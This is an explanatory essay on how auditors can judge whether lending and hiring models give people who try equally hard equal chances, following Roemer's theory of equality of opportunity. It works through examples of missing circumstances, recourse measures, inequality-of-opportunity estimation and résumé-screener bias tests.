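The second formula omits the rank π, so nobody has to compare people at particular ranks. Heidari and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for an auditor without data on effort. But the score no longer shows whether people who tried equally hard did equally well. Roemer's usual rule keeps that information because it takes the minimum at each rank before averaging.

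Suppose each type has equal numbers of people at a lower and a higher rank of effort, and two models give them these utilities:

| | Type A, lower rank | Type A, higher rank | Type B, lower rank | Type B, higher rank | Lowest type average | Roemer's usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Model 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both types average 5 under model 1, so model 1 beats model 2 on the first measure. Roemer's rule instead averages the worse-off type's result at each rank. Under model 1, those results are 2 at the lower rank and 5 at the higher one, which average 3.5, so model 2 wins. The two types' averages are equal under model 1 only because type A gets 3 less than type B at the lower rank and 3 more at the higher one.

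Suppose a third model gives both types 2 at the lower rank and 8 at the higher rank. Both measures score it at 5. If the lender changes the model so that type A's harder-working members get 2 and the others get 8, the type averages stay at 5, so the first measure doesn't change even though type A's members now lose by trying harder. Roemer's score falls to 2.

Heidari and colleagues chose their version because it is simpler to compute, and they cite Roemer's earlier remark that he had no strong preference. But in *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization* (2013), Roemer credits the average-first rule to the economist Dirk van de Gaer and says he prefers his own rule. Economists call Roemer's approach *ex post* and van de Gaer's *ex ante*, because van de Gaer's values each type's prospects before anyone has chosen how hard to try. The ex ante approach is a reasonable way to compare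 groups' prospects, but it doesn't test whether equal effort brings equal results.

The two rules agree whenever the same type is worst off at every rank. In an example Roemer gives, Austrian men whose parents had the least schooling had the lowest incomes at almost every rank in 2005. In the lending example, the same type is worst off at every rank if the objective is getting a loan and repaying it, so both rules score the single cutoff at 3.7% and the paired cutoffs at 30.1%. An auditor who has some measure of effort can check whether the worst-off type changes from rank to rank. If it does, the lowest average will always overstate Roemer's score.

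### What goes into the utility function

Any such score also depends on how much the auditor thinks each result matters to people. Suppose a repaid loan benefits a borrower by 1 unit and a default harms them by k units. For every 1,000 disadvantaged applicants, the paired cutoffs produce 264 more repaid loans and 111 more defaults than the single cutoff, so they score higher only if k is below about 2.4. The auditor can't determine k from the approval records. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues more generally that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

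The utility function can also bring effort back into the score, though not in the way Roemer intended. Suppose the auditor uses u = a − d, setting a to 1 for applicants who get a loan and d to 1 for those who are due one because they would repay. Each type's average is then its approval rate minus its repayment rate. With 850 loans to give to 1,000 applicants of each type, the best score comes from approving 50% of the advantaged type and 35% of the disadvantaged type, because both approval rates are then 30 points below the repayment rates of 80% and 65%. The approval rates therefore differ by the same 15 points that circumstances produced in the repayment rates. An auditor who wants to follow Roemer should leave d out and score only what people get, which would give 425 loans to each type.

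Heidari and colleagues tested their measure on data about 1,994 American communities. They trained a model to predict violent crime per person from features such as family income and police numbers, reasoning that predictions might affect policing, property values and investment. The types were majority-white neighborhoods and neighborhoods where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. They compared models that maximized the average utility of the worst-off type with models built by an earlier method that controls differences in errors. The earlier method soon brought those differences close to zero, but it left the worst-off type with much lower average utility. Heidari and colleagues conclude that using the wrong measure can have "devastating" effects on a disadvantaged group.

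They say openly that they made up the utility functions for illustration. Those functions deserve a closer look, because they largely determine the result. With y for actual safety and ŷ for predicted safety, both scaled so that 1 means the least crime, the formulas simplify to

$$u_{\text{white}}=1-0.5\,\hat{y}(1-y) \qquad u_{\text{minority}}=1+3\hat{y}y+2\hat{y}-y$$

A majority-white neighborhood can't score above 1 unless a prediction falls below zero. If predictions are accurate (ŷ = y), the other neighborhoods score 1 + y + 3y², which is never below 1. The majority-white type therefore has the lowest average, which is the opposite of the disadvantage the test was meant to illustrate. The model can raise that average only by predicting *more* crime in majority-white neighborhoods.

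The test shows that a model can equalize errors and still score badly on a measure of welfare. It provides no evidence that equalizing errors has harmed any real neighborhood, and because the data describe places, it provides none about the effort of individuals. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) supports the general warning, arguing that forcing a model to satisfy a fairness measure often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated the measure and can hurt the people it was meant to protect.

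### Replacing effort with any justification

Loi and colleagues go further from Roemer. Their principle, *fair equality of chances*, replaces effort with a "justifier", J, which stands for whatever makes unequal outcomes just. It could be responsibility, need or merit. If U is the benefit or harm and G is the person's social group, a decision procedure is fair only if

$$E(U \mid G=g,\,J=j)=E(U \mid G=g',\,J=j)$$

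for every pair of groups and every value of J. People with equal claims must have equal expectations, on average, whatever group they belong to. This is a necessary condition for fairness, and a procedure that meets it may still be unfair for some other reason.

A procedure can be fair under this principle and still have an unjust outcome. A lottery for medicine is fair, for example, but it leaves many of the sickest people without treatment. The principle also allows luck to favor some individuals over others with equal claims, as long as it doesn't favor one socially important group. If a court wrongly convicts more people born on even dates than on odd ones, that is unjust to those people but not necessarily unfair, whereas a higher rate of wrongful convictions among Black defendants would be unfair.

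Loi and colleagues apply the principle to a city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. Need is the justifier and the cash is the benefit, so the city should equalize error rates. They admit that if Black children leave school more often, equal error rates will leave White recipients less likely than Black recipients to have needed the cash.

Loi and colleagues make a weaker case for equal predictive value. In their example, a company assesses whether amateur drivers can safely try a Formula 1 race. They adopt a moral theory which says that drivers whom the company advises to race deserve to survive, while those it warns have no comparable claim. They call this choice of theory ad hoc, and concede that perhaps no sound theory of justice supports equal predictive value in realistic cases.

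Because the justifier can be changed, the principle is also useful where effort is irrelevant. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, apply it to systems that generate text or images. They ask what the harm or benefit is, which factors are morally arbitrary, and which are "morally decisive", meaning that they justify different treatment. They examined three measures of stereotyping in generated text and found that all three rest on the assumption that no factors are decisive. One compares the emotional tone of sentences about different occupations, such as baker and accountant, although a difference in tone may sometimes be justified.

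Truong and colleagues also discuss paid subscriptions. Paying for a chatbot seems a fair reason to get better service, but it shuts out poorer users. They suggest that developers reduce the correlation with income or set a threshold for when payment counts as decisive, but don't say where it should be. Dana's schooling presents the same difficulty, though Roemer's ranking at least gives the auditor a procedure in that case.

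In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent an American chief executive, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, while women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of residents. Zheng and colleagues point out that the outputs don't determine which figure is the right comparison. They cite Truong and colleagues for the view that the make-up of a workforce can't show which of its causes are morally decisive.

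The principle also covers fewer circumstances than Roemer's theory, because it protects only groups that matter in many areas of social life. Race and sex clearly qualify, and class may, but growing up in a home without books probably doesn't. Roemer would count that as a circumstance if anyone had measured it. Under fair equality of chances it can count as luck, so a lender could mark applicants down for it as long as the effect balanced out across the protected groups.

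For a lender's inputs, the verdict depends on what the auditor chooses as J. If J is the feature itself, the single cutoff of 1.2 is fair, because applicants with equal values get equal decisions, and the paired cutoffs are unfair. If J is a person's rank within their type, the verdicts reverse. Fair equality of chances requires the auditor to state their choice but allows either one, so Dana and the lender could both endorse the principle and still disagree about her schooling.

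## What an audit can do when effort is not recorded

An auditor who chooses rank within type as the justifier has to rank people without a record of effort. In practice, the auditor treats whatever the recorded circumstances don't explain as effort. Statisticians call this remainder a *residual*, and effort may be only part of it.

Dana, for example, earns 2,000 dollars more than the income equation predicts from her schooling. She may have worked overtime, an aunt may have found her the job, her firm may have had a good year, or she may have entered a one-off bonus as regular pay. Her application would show 34,000 dollars in every case.

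Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023), in *The roots of inequality*, treat each person's income as the average for people with the same recorded circumstances plus an error term, and they point out that the error term mixes fair causes with unfair ones. Written out in full, the equation is

$$\text{income} = \text{average for the type} + (\text{effort} + \text{missing circumstances} + \text{luck} + \text{recording error})$$

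The auditor knows the income and can estimate the average. Together these give the sum in the brackets but not any of its four parts. Data on more applicants would make the average more precise but would not separate the parts. Roemer's method of inferring effort from results assumes that the last three parts are zero.

Better data can reduce some of the error. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) uses a Spanish survey that records one year of income for people of different ages, so a low income may only mean that someone is young. It corrects for this by estimating how income changes with age within each type. Several years of records for the same person would also help average out temporary luck. But a longer record wouldn't separate a lack of effort from a bad school, because either can lower someone's income every year.

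### One type that is really two

A missing circumstance can reverse an audit's verdict. In the lending example, the disadvantaged type's feature is spread evenly from 0.25 to 1.25. Suppose half of these people went to schools that stopped at age 16, and their values are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. The other half went to ordinary schools, and their values are spread evenly from 0.75 to 1.25. The lender never asked about schools, so the auditor sees only the combined even spread, with no gap to suggest that a circumstance is missing.

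The auditor ranks an applicant with a value of 0.75 at the median of the type, but 0.75 is the highest value among people from the bad schools and the lowest among people from the ordinary ones. The auditor ranks applicants with values of 0.74 and 0.76 almost equally, at the 49th and 51st percentiles. If the first went to a bad school and the second to an ordinary one, as their values suggest, the first is at the 98th percentile of people with the same schooling and the second is at the 2nd.

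The paired cutoffs passed the rank test, with 42.5% of each type approved. But for the two halves of the disadvantaged type, the cutoff of 0.825 gives approval rates of

$$\text{bad schools: } 0\% \qquad \text{ordinary schools: } \frac{1.25-0.825}{1.25-0.75}=85\%$$

All 425 of the disadvantaged type's loans go to people from the ordinary schools. If the auditor scores the policy by its worst-off type's approval rate, the score falls from 42.5% to zero. The single cutoff of 1.2 also scores zero, so the paired cutoffs no longer score better.

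Three-quarters of the variance within the disadvantaged type comes from the difference between the schools, but the auditor would attribute it to effort. The same records could also have arisen if everyone in the type had gone to the same school, in which case the paired cutoffs would treat equal effort equally. The auditor can't tell from the lender's data which case they are in.

Even with a complete list of circumstances, it might be unclear whose effort should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four people whose talent is a matter of luck. Adam has little talent and makes little effort, but he would have worked hard if he had been talented. Beatrice is talented and works hard, but wouldn't have done so without her talent. Claude works hard and Dorothy doesn't, and talent would make no difference to either of them. If we reward actual effort, Adam can complain that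 only bad luck separates him from Beatrice. If we also reward the effort people would have made with a different level of talent, Claude gets more than Beatrice, who can complain that she works just as hard. Roemer's ranking uses actual effort, so it doesn't address Adam's complaint. To consider that complaint, an auditor would need to know what Adam would have done with more talent.

### Roemer's lower bound

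Roemer's method counts circumstances missing from the data as effort, so he regards any measurement of how much income inequality comes from circumstances as a lower bound.

The argument depends on how economists usually make the measurement. They replace each person's income with the average for their type, then measure the inequality that remains. With variance as the measure, total inequality divides into two parts:

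$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid C]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid C)\big]$$

Here Y is the outcome and C is the recorded circumstances. The first part is inequality between types, which researchers attribute to circumstances. The second is inequality within types, which they attribute to effort. Recording another circumstance splits some types into smaller ones, which can move variance from the second part to the first but never back, because averaging over a group can hide differences within it but can't create them.

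In the lending example, differences between the advantaged and disadvantaged types account for 63% of the variance in the feature. If the auditor also records which school people attended, circumstances account for 77%.

The bound applies to all circumstances together, but the estimated effect of any one of them can fall when an auditor records more circumstances. For example, the gap that the auditor attributes to race may shrink once they also record parental income.

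### When the lower bound fails

The argument assumes that researchers know each type's true average. With a sample, they have to estimate it, and the average of a type with only ten people may be high or low by chance. The calculation counts these chance differences as inequality between types. Brunori, Peragine and Serlenga show in *Upward and Downward Bias When Measuring Inequality of Opportunity* that this can make estimates of inequality too high.

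The size of the problem is easy to work out when circumstances have no effect at all. If a researcher sorts N people into K types at random, differences between the types will account for an average share of

$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}$$

of the variance. An auditor who surveys 2,000 applicants and uses Roemer's 128 types would therefore find that circumstances explain about 6% of the differences among them, even if they explain nothing. Ten circumstances with three values each would create 59,049 types, far more than 2,000 answers could fill.

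Brunori, Hufe and Mahler use an algorithm to find which types the data can support. It builds a *regression tree* by testing each circumstance for a link with income and choosing the one with the strongest evidence. If that evidence is strong enough, it splits the sample in two at the point where the difference is clearest. It repeats this within each part until no circumstance passes the test. The final groups are the types. Since a single tree can change a lot when the sample changes slightly, they also average 200 trees into a *forest*, each built on a random sample of about 60% of the data.

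"The Roots of Inequality" compared random forests with older methods on survey data from 31 European countries. Forests were the best at predicting the incomes of people whose data hadn't been used to build the model. A conventional regression gave a higher estimate of unequal opportunity than the forest in 21 of the countries, and it made Sweden and the Netherlands look about as unequal as Germany and France.

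Brunori, Hufe and Mahler acknowledge that trees don't solve the problem of missing circumstances. If the lender never asked about schools, a tree can't divide the disadvantaged type by school. They also note that an estimate higher than the forest's might be closer to the truth, because every method lacks some circumstances. In a small sample, a tree may also miss a real difference because too few people show it.

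*Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) separates these errors for 29 European countries. Correcting for overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in the data, lowered the estimates. But machine learning methods also tend to make predictions for different people too similar, and correcting for that raised the estimates in every country. Together, the two corrections could raise or lower an estimate.

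The 2026 work on Spain still describes these estimates as lower bounds that rise as more circumstances are included, although its own estimate hardly changed when it used all 15 circumstances in the survey. That stability is some reassurance that nothing more can be learned from the survey's questions, but it isn't evidence about anything the survey left out.

A larger sample would reduce overfitting, but it wouldn't help if the differences between types have the wrong causes. Ackermans (2022), in *Causal bias in measures of inequality of opportunity*, imagines pupils whose ambition determines both how prestigious a school they attend and how productive they later become. Suppose that employers pay only for productivity. People from prestigious schools will earn more, so a regression will suggest that the school raised their pay, even though it had no effect. If α is the true effect of prestige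 on pay, β is the effect of productivity, and each unit of ambition adds r units of prestige and s units of productivity, the regression finds

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta s}{r}$$

The second term has nothing to do with the school, and it remains even if the researcher has measured every circumstance.

This example is a weaker objection to Roemer's theory than it seems. He counts everything about a child before 16 as a circumstance, so he would probably include the ambition that got the child into the school. The regression would then misestimate the school's effect but still correctly attribute the inequality to circumstances.

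In a stronger example from Ackermans, hard-working people from poor backgrounds emigrate, and those who remain make poor backgrounds look worse than they are. A lender's data can be skewed in the same way. If the top quarter of the disadvantaged type leave for a credit union, the average gap between the two types among the lender's remaining applicants rises from 0.75 to 0.875, which overstates it by a sixth. If the bottom quarter left instead, the lender's data would understate the gap. Ackermans knows of no study of unequal opportunity that has shown such movements to be small enough to ignore.

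An auditor can call an estimate a lower bound only if the types are large enough, the applicants are typical of their types, and there is good reason to think that the circumstances caused the differences. Roemer also requires a causal theory, though he and Trannoy wrote that correlation alone is relevant if the aim is only to measure inequality.

### Scoring how far people have come

Given these problems, some researchers have tried to measure effort from people's histories. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, start from a philosophical account of effort as a force that someone exerts against resistance. They borrow Newton's law that force is mass times acceleration, replacing mass with disadvantages outside the person's control and acceleration with growth in something relevant, such as income. Their formula for income is

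$$E=m\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Here m is the person's disadvantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is the average yearly change in their income, in tens of thousands of dollars. The fraction is 0.5 if income is flat and approaches 1 as income grows faster.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate growth, g, from running totals of income, which oddly leaves out any change from the first year to the second. In one of their illustrations, a person earns 60,000 dollars, then 90,000, then 100,000, and the formula counts only the last increase of 10,000. With the four years of data in their main test, g is half the difference between the fourth year's income and the second's, so the first year's income has no effect.

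An experiment with 149 American graduates tested whether people care about growth. The hypotheses and analysis were registered before anyone was recruited. Some participants compared defendants by their arrests over four years, and others compared households by their incomes. Participants rated how much each pair differed in trajectory, in total and overall. They also gave each defendant a fair score for the risk of a violent crime on bail, or each household a fair score for the risk of not paying a credit card bill. The table shows how closely each kind of difference tracked the participants' judgments, where 1 means a perfect match in rank order and 0 means no relationship.

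| | Overall difference, arrests | Gap in risk scores, arrests | Overall difference, income | Gap in risk scores, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in trajectory | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference in total | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Trajectory had the stronger correlation in all four comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant. When participants explained their risk scores in writing, they were also about two to three times as likely to mention only the trajectory as only the total.

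This is good evidence that people look at trends, but weaker evidence that they regard trends as effort. Someone might give a household with rising income a low risk score only because it looks more likely to pay. One participant wondered whether a household's income had changed because of retirement or a lost job. The experiment also didn't test the other half of the formula, which gives disadvantaged people more credit for the same growth. Most of the Americans in Andre's experiments made no such allowance.

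Nguyen and colleagues then applied the formula to 704 households in a Federal Reserve survey, using their incomes from 2019 to 2022. They trained three models to predict who would miss a credit card payment. They sorted households into bands by effort score and checked whether the average predicted risk within each band was similar across races, sexes and ages. One model, a random forest, was the fairest on race and age. On sex, it was among the fairest overall but among the least fair for households with high effort scores, which an audit that ignored effort would have missed.

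The survey didn't record whether people had grown up poor, so the paper uses race as a stand-in, which it describes as imperfect. In 2012, 39% of Black children and 13% of White children in the United States were living in poverty. Dividing each group's rate by the higher one gives m = 1 for every Black household and m = 1/3 for every White household. The same income path therefore scores three times as high for a Black household as for a White one. If income is flat, for example, the scores are 0.5 and 0.17.

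A White household can never reach a score of one-third, however fast its income grows, while a Black household scores one-third if its income falls by about 6,900 dollars a year. The band from 0.2 to 0.3 groups White households whose incomes rose by about 4,000 to 22,000 dollars a year with Black households whose incomes fell by about 8,500 to 13,900. A model that predicted the same risk for both groups would pass the test, although few people would say the two groups had tried equally hard.

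Most Black children weren't poor in 2012 and some White children were, so the stand-in gives a Black surgeon's daughter full credit for a disadvantage she never had and gives a White child of poor parents only a third of that credit. This repeats the mistake of treating the two halves of the disadvantaged type as one. Even with accurate data on childhood poverty, there is no clear reason to multiply growth by m. An auditor could instead rank each household's income growth among people who grew up in similar circumstances, as Roemer would. That would avoid the arbitrary factor of three, but it would still count luck as effort, and many households lost income during the pandemic for reasons they couldn't control.

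Nguyen and colleagues warn that a dishonest auditor could choose the years and the measure of disadvantage that make a model look fair. They also leave open whether people who made more effort should get better results. Their group test requires only that people with similar scores get similar predictions, so a model could pass it while treating people worse the harder they tried.

### Counting what rejected applicants would have to do

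Another group of researchers measures *recourse*, the changes a rejected person could make to get a favourable decision. Several use "effort" to mean how difficult those changes would be.

Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a version that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It takes one feature that a person could change and finds the lowest value t at which their expected result Y would reach a target γ. The effort is the distance from their present value, tᵢ:

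$$\text{effort}_i=\min\{t: E[Y_i(t)]\ge\gamma\}-t_i$$

Dana scores 47 and needs 50. In the lender's equations, another year of schooling would add one point directly and two through her income, so the effort required of her is one year. Huang's test compares this figure across groups for people with similar records. Someone in the favored group with 13 years of schooling and an income of 34,000 dollars would also need one more year, so the model passes.

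In 2022, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed a different test, which applies counterfactual fairness to recourse. They ask whether recourse would have been equally difficult if the person had belonged to another group. In the favored group, Dana would have scored 53 and needed no recourse, so the same model fails this test. The results differ because Huang's test holds Dana's schooling fixed, while von Kügelgen's changes it along with her group, since group membership affected it. Raimondi and colleagues explain that a model can also be counterfactually fair and still make recourse harder for one group, or offer fair recourse without being counterfactually fair.

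Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi reversed the question in 2019 by setting a limit on how much people can change and comparing the best results each group could then achieve. If everyone in the lending example could add 0.1 to their feature, the single cutoff of 1.2 would approve 90% of the advantaged type and 15% of the disadvantaged type.

These are useful measures of the burden a model places on people it rejects, but they don't measure the effort those people have already made. Suppose two applicants both score 47 when the pass mark is 50. One studied at night for years, while the other had a better start and did very little. Both need three more points, so the measured burden of recourse can be the same for each. Past effort can even make the burden look light, because someone who has worked their way up to 49 needs only one more point.

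Recourse measures also have the problem of missing circumstances. Under the single cutoff, rejected disadvantaged applicants need to add an average of 0.475 to their feature, and rejected advantaged applicants need to add 0.1. Under the paired cutoffs, both averages are 0.2875, so the policy looks fair. But among the disadvantaged type, rejected applicants from the bad schools need an average of 0.325, while those from the ordinary schools need only 0.0375.

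Averages can also mislead because some people may have no realistic way to get approved, and they drop out of the average. Raimondi and colleagues therefore report the share of each group for whom recourse is possible as well as its average cost. Otherwise, a model could appear to treat a group better by putting approval out of reach for its worst-off members.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) connects recourse to Roemer's types and follows people through repeated attempts. In each of the simulation's 20 rounds, 1,000 people compete for 100 places, the winners leave, and 100 new people arrive. The advantaged and disadvantaged groups have equally strong top performers, but the disadvantaged group's weaker members start further behind.

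When the disadvantaged group started three standard deviations behind and both groups worked equally hard, successful disadvantaged applicants had made 1.64 times as much effort as successful advantaged ones and had needed 1.57 more rounds. Yet the two groups won places at nearly equal rates, so an audit of approval rates would have found nothing wrong. When the disadvantaged group worked twice as hard, the difference in rounds almost disappeared, but its members still made 1.61 times as much effort for each success.

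Bell and colleagues then tried filling places with the top scorers from each group, in proportion to the group's size, which is close to Roemer's ranking within types. When both groups made equal effort, this cut the ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and removed nearly all of the difference in time. But when the disadvantaged group was already working twice as hard, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.61 to 1.67. They also tested an earlier method meant to put rejected people from each group at the same distance from approval. In one run, it gradually reversed the model until people had to make their qualifications worse to get a place.

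The simulation has data on effort only because its designers decided how much effort each person would make. Bell and colleagues knew of no public data on what real people did after an algorithm rejected them and told them what to change. A lender that kept such records could measure how long its rejected applicants took to get a loan, but it still wouldn't know how hard the change had been for them.

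### What an auditor can still report

None of these substitutes measures effort in Roemer's sense. An auditor can still reach some conclusions without measuring effort, and it's easier to show that a model is unfair than that it is fair.

If a policy gives people who tried equally hard the same chance of a loan, whatever their circumstances, then every type must have the same approval rate, because effort ranks are spread in the same way within every type. Any group made up of several types must have that rate too. So if the auditor finds different approval rates for two groups defined by real circumstances, the policy can't be treating equal effort equally, and taking further circumstances into account couldn't change that conclusion. The single cutoff, which approves 80% of one type and 5% of the other, fails even though nobody has observed effort. The auditor does need enough applicants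 to rule out chance, and the applicants must be typical of their types. But equal approval rates prove very little, because they may hide a difference like the one between the schools.

If a policy doesn't fail in this way, the auditor can give a separate verdict for each of several lists of circumstances. Suppose a lender that knows about the schools sets three cutoffs: 1.575 for the advantaged type, 1.0375 for disadvantaged people from ordinary schools and 0.5375 for those from the bad schools. The table compares this policy with the other two.

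| Policy | Verdict on the recorded types | Verdict with schools added |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | Fails: approves 80% and 5% | Fails: approves 80%, 10% and 0% |
| Two cutoffs | Passes: approves 42.5% of each | Fails: approves 42.5%, 85% and 0% |
| Three cutoffs | Fails: equal rates, but unequal chances at the same rank | Passes: approves 42.5% of each, with equal chances at the same rank |

The three cutoffs fail on the shorter list because the auditor sees a disadvantaged applicant at 0.6, apparently at the 35th percentile, get a loan that an advantaged applicant at the 35th percentile doesn't get. An incomplete list can therefore make a fair policy look unfair, as well as the reverse. (This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, which concerns approval rates and not chances at a particular rank.)

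To report a verdict for each list of circumstances, the auditor needs data on every circumstance in the longest list, at least for a random sample of applicants. The auditor should publish the lists before looking at any results. Otherwise, the lender could advertise only the list on which its model passed. If the verdicts differ, the report should name the circumstance responsible.

When a circumstance is missing altogether, the auditor can calculate how much harm it could be hiding. Suppose a type has an approval rate of a, and an unrecorded group makes up a share w of it. That group's own approval rate must lie between

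$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a-(1-w)}{w}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{w}\right)$$

If 42.5% of a type gets loans and the unrecorded group is half of the type, the group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 85%. If the group is a tenth of the type, the range is 0% to 100%. These bounds require no assumption about effort, but they are often too wide to be useful.

A *sensitivity analysis* narrows the bounds by assuming a limit on how strong the missing circumstance is. In the school example, the missing circumstance split the disadvantaged type perfectly into a lower and an upper half, whose averages were 0.5 apart. Suppose instead that school matters for only some people, and that everyone else's value is unrelated to their school. The gap in approval rates then shrinks in proportion to the gap between the schools' averages, by 17 percentage points for every 0.1. If the auditor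 tolerates a gap of 10 points, the paired cutoffs pass as long as the schools' averages differ by less than about 0.06. The recorded types differ by 0.75, so a missing circumstance with only about 8% of that effect could overturn the verdict. A reader familiar with local schools can judge whether that's likely.

But the auditor has to justify the limit with evidence from outside the lender's records. Economists have met the same difficulty. In 2007, Bourguignon and colleagues tried to bound unequal opportunity by testing a wide range of guesses about how closely circumstances are related to unobserved causes of income. Ackermans argues that this can't narrow the answer beyond what researchers already know about those causes. He also mentions a method by Niehues and Peichl that aims to add an upper bound to Roemer's lower one. But if the lower bound can be too high, the true value may not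 lie between them.

Sometimes an auditor should refuse to certify the model. The auditor needs to decide in advance how much uncertainty would justify refusing. Moramarco, Brunori and Salas-Rojo (2024), in *Biases in inequality of opportunity estimates*, suggest one way to decide whether a sample is large enough. They point out that researchers comparing types can mistakenly treat two types as different when their prospects are the same, and so count some of the effects of effort as unfair. Researchers can also miss a real difference, and so leave unfair inequality uncorrected. Statisticians can use the sample size to calculate the risk of this second mistake.

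For example, suppose one type's true approval rate is 40% and another's is 45%. A lender with 20,000 applicants divided evenly among Roemer's 128 types would have about 156 people in each. With that many, a standard test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,500 people in each type, or nearly 200,000 in all. An auditor who found no difference among 20,000 applicants would therefore have little reason to conclude that none existed. Merging some types would put more people in each, but the auditor would then know less about the circumstances that had separated them.

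Roemer replied to his critics that policy makers only need to get things approximately right. That is a good reason to choose the better of two imperfect models, and an auditor who refuses to certify either can still say which does better on the recorded circumstances. But an auditor who certifies a model is telling applicants that it treats equal effort equally, and needs some evidence that the approximation is close. If the lender is paying for the audit, it should agree before the work begins to publish any refusal. The refusal should list the missing circumstances and how many answers about them the auditor would need, so that the lender can collect those answers.

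## Auditing a hiring model

An auditor of a hiring model usually has to list many missing circumstances, because résumés contain almost nothing about how applicants grew up. Suppose Dana, who didn't get her loan, applies for a better-paid office job. Her résumé shows one year of college, no degree and several years with a local employer. It omits her parents' schooling and the job she turned down to stay near her friends, so neither the model nor the auditor can use these facts.

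### What lies behind six common inputs

Employers know more about the origins of some inputs than others.

| Input | Circumstances that may feed it | Effort it may record | What the employer usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and college | Parents' money and schooling, local schools | Study, staying enrolled | College and grades, but nothing about the family |
| Years of experience | Local jobs, past discrimination, health | Staying in work, learning the trade | Dates and job titles; much more for its own staff |
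| Gaps in employment | Illness, sick relatives, plant closures | Deciding not to look for work | Dates, rarely reasons |
| Test scores | Schooling, paid preparation | Practice, care | The score, and later performance ratings for those it hired |
| Referrals | Family, friends, neighborhood | A reputation earned at work | The name of the person who made the referral |
| Unpaid internships | Whether parents could cover the rent | Work done as an intern | Reviews of its own interns only |

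A model that scores applicants by their college is largely scoring what happened before they turned 18. The sorting can start earlier. Roemer notes that in 2020 only 10 Black students passed the entrance exam for Stuyvesant, a selective public high school in New York City. Children take that exam well before the age at which Roemer would hold them responsible for anything, so any advantage the school gives them in college admissions is a circumstance. Finishing a degree is different because students are adults by then, although some drop out for lack of money. An employer could at least score whether applicants finished a degree separately from which college they attended.

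Test scores have similar origins. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, which overstates the college potential of students who can pay for a lot of preparation and understates the potential of those who can't. On an aptitude test that the US government used for job referrals in the 1980s, the average Black applicant scored about 0.9 standard deviations below the majority group's average, or at roughly the 18th percentile of majority applicants.

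A hiring model that uses experience as an input can reproduce discrimination by a candidate's previous employer. Arif Khan and colleagues imagine an investment bank that gives women smaller portfolios and promotes them more slowly. When a senior job opens, the men have better records, so they win it even though everyone is judged on qualifications. Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because the law forbids discrimination in on-the-job training but lets employers use the resulting differences in skill. A bank filling the post from its own staff could check who received which assignments, but a bank hiring from outside sees only job titles and dates.

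Gaps in employment are harder to interpret. One applicant may have spent two years nursing a dying father and another may have spent them surfing, but their résumés would show the same gap. The first applicant probably worked harder than most, but Roemer only counts work as effort if it raises a person's chance of achieving the objective, and this work lowered it. The father's illness is a circumstance, so the auditor would ideally compare this applicant with others who had a sick parent. An employer could ask applicants to explain gaps, but the answers may reveal illnesses or pregnancies that it would rather not know about when deciding.

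Referrals are easier than internships to separate into effort and circumstance, because the employer can ask the person making the referral how they know the applicant. A former manager's recommendation is evidence about the applicant's work, while a cousin's is mostly evidence about the applicant's family. With internships, the employer knows whether it paid its own interns, but not how an applicant managed to work unpaid elsewhere.

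### How auditors test résumé screeners

Few audits look into any of this. Most use an attribute-swap test, which was first developed for human recruiters. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in a name or some other signal, then count the callbacks. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names.

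Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, automate the method. Most of them work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. They had language models write a neutral résumé, with no sign of who the candidate was, for each of 100 invented candidates across five jobs. The language models then wrote nine altered versions of each résumé, which kept the qualifications fixed but added a single signal of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. A ranking model of a kind that employers commonly use then compared all 1,000 résumés with the job descriptions.

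Changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the chosen tolerances for every signal. The measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking picked out qualified people gave some borderline results. One of these came from the neutral résumés, which contained no signal to discriminate against. The candidates were invented and race wasn't among the traits, so the results are better evidence that the method is practical than that any particular screener is fair.

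In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested many more decisions. He trained a simple model on census data, using an income above 50,000 dollars as a proxy for passing a résumé screen. For each of 14,653 people, he then set sex, race and age group to the values he treated as privileged. He left education, weekly hours and type of employer unchanged, and calls these "merit" features. The model's decision changed for 8.0% of people. Only 0.9% went from rejected to accepted, so the other 7.1% must have gone from accepted to rejected.

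Before any correction, the model accepted women 0.078 times as often as men. Reversing every changed decision raised the ratio to 0.449. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the *four-fifths rule*), so the corrected model still fails badly. Much of the improvement also seems to come from accepting fewer people, since the corrections would cut the overall acceptance rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Closing a gap in that way does not count as an improvement under Roemer's rule.

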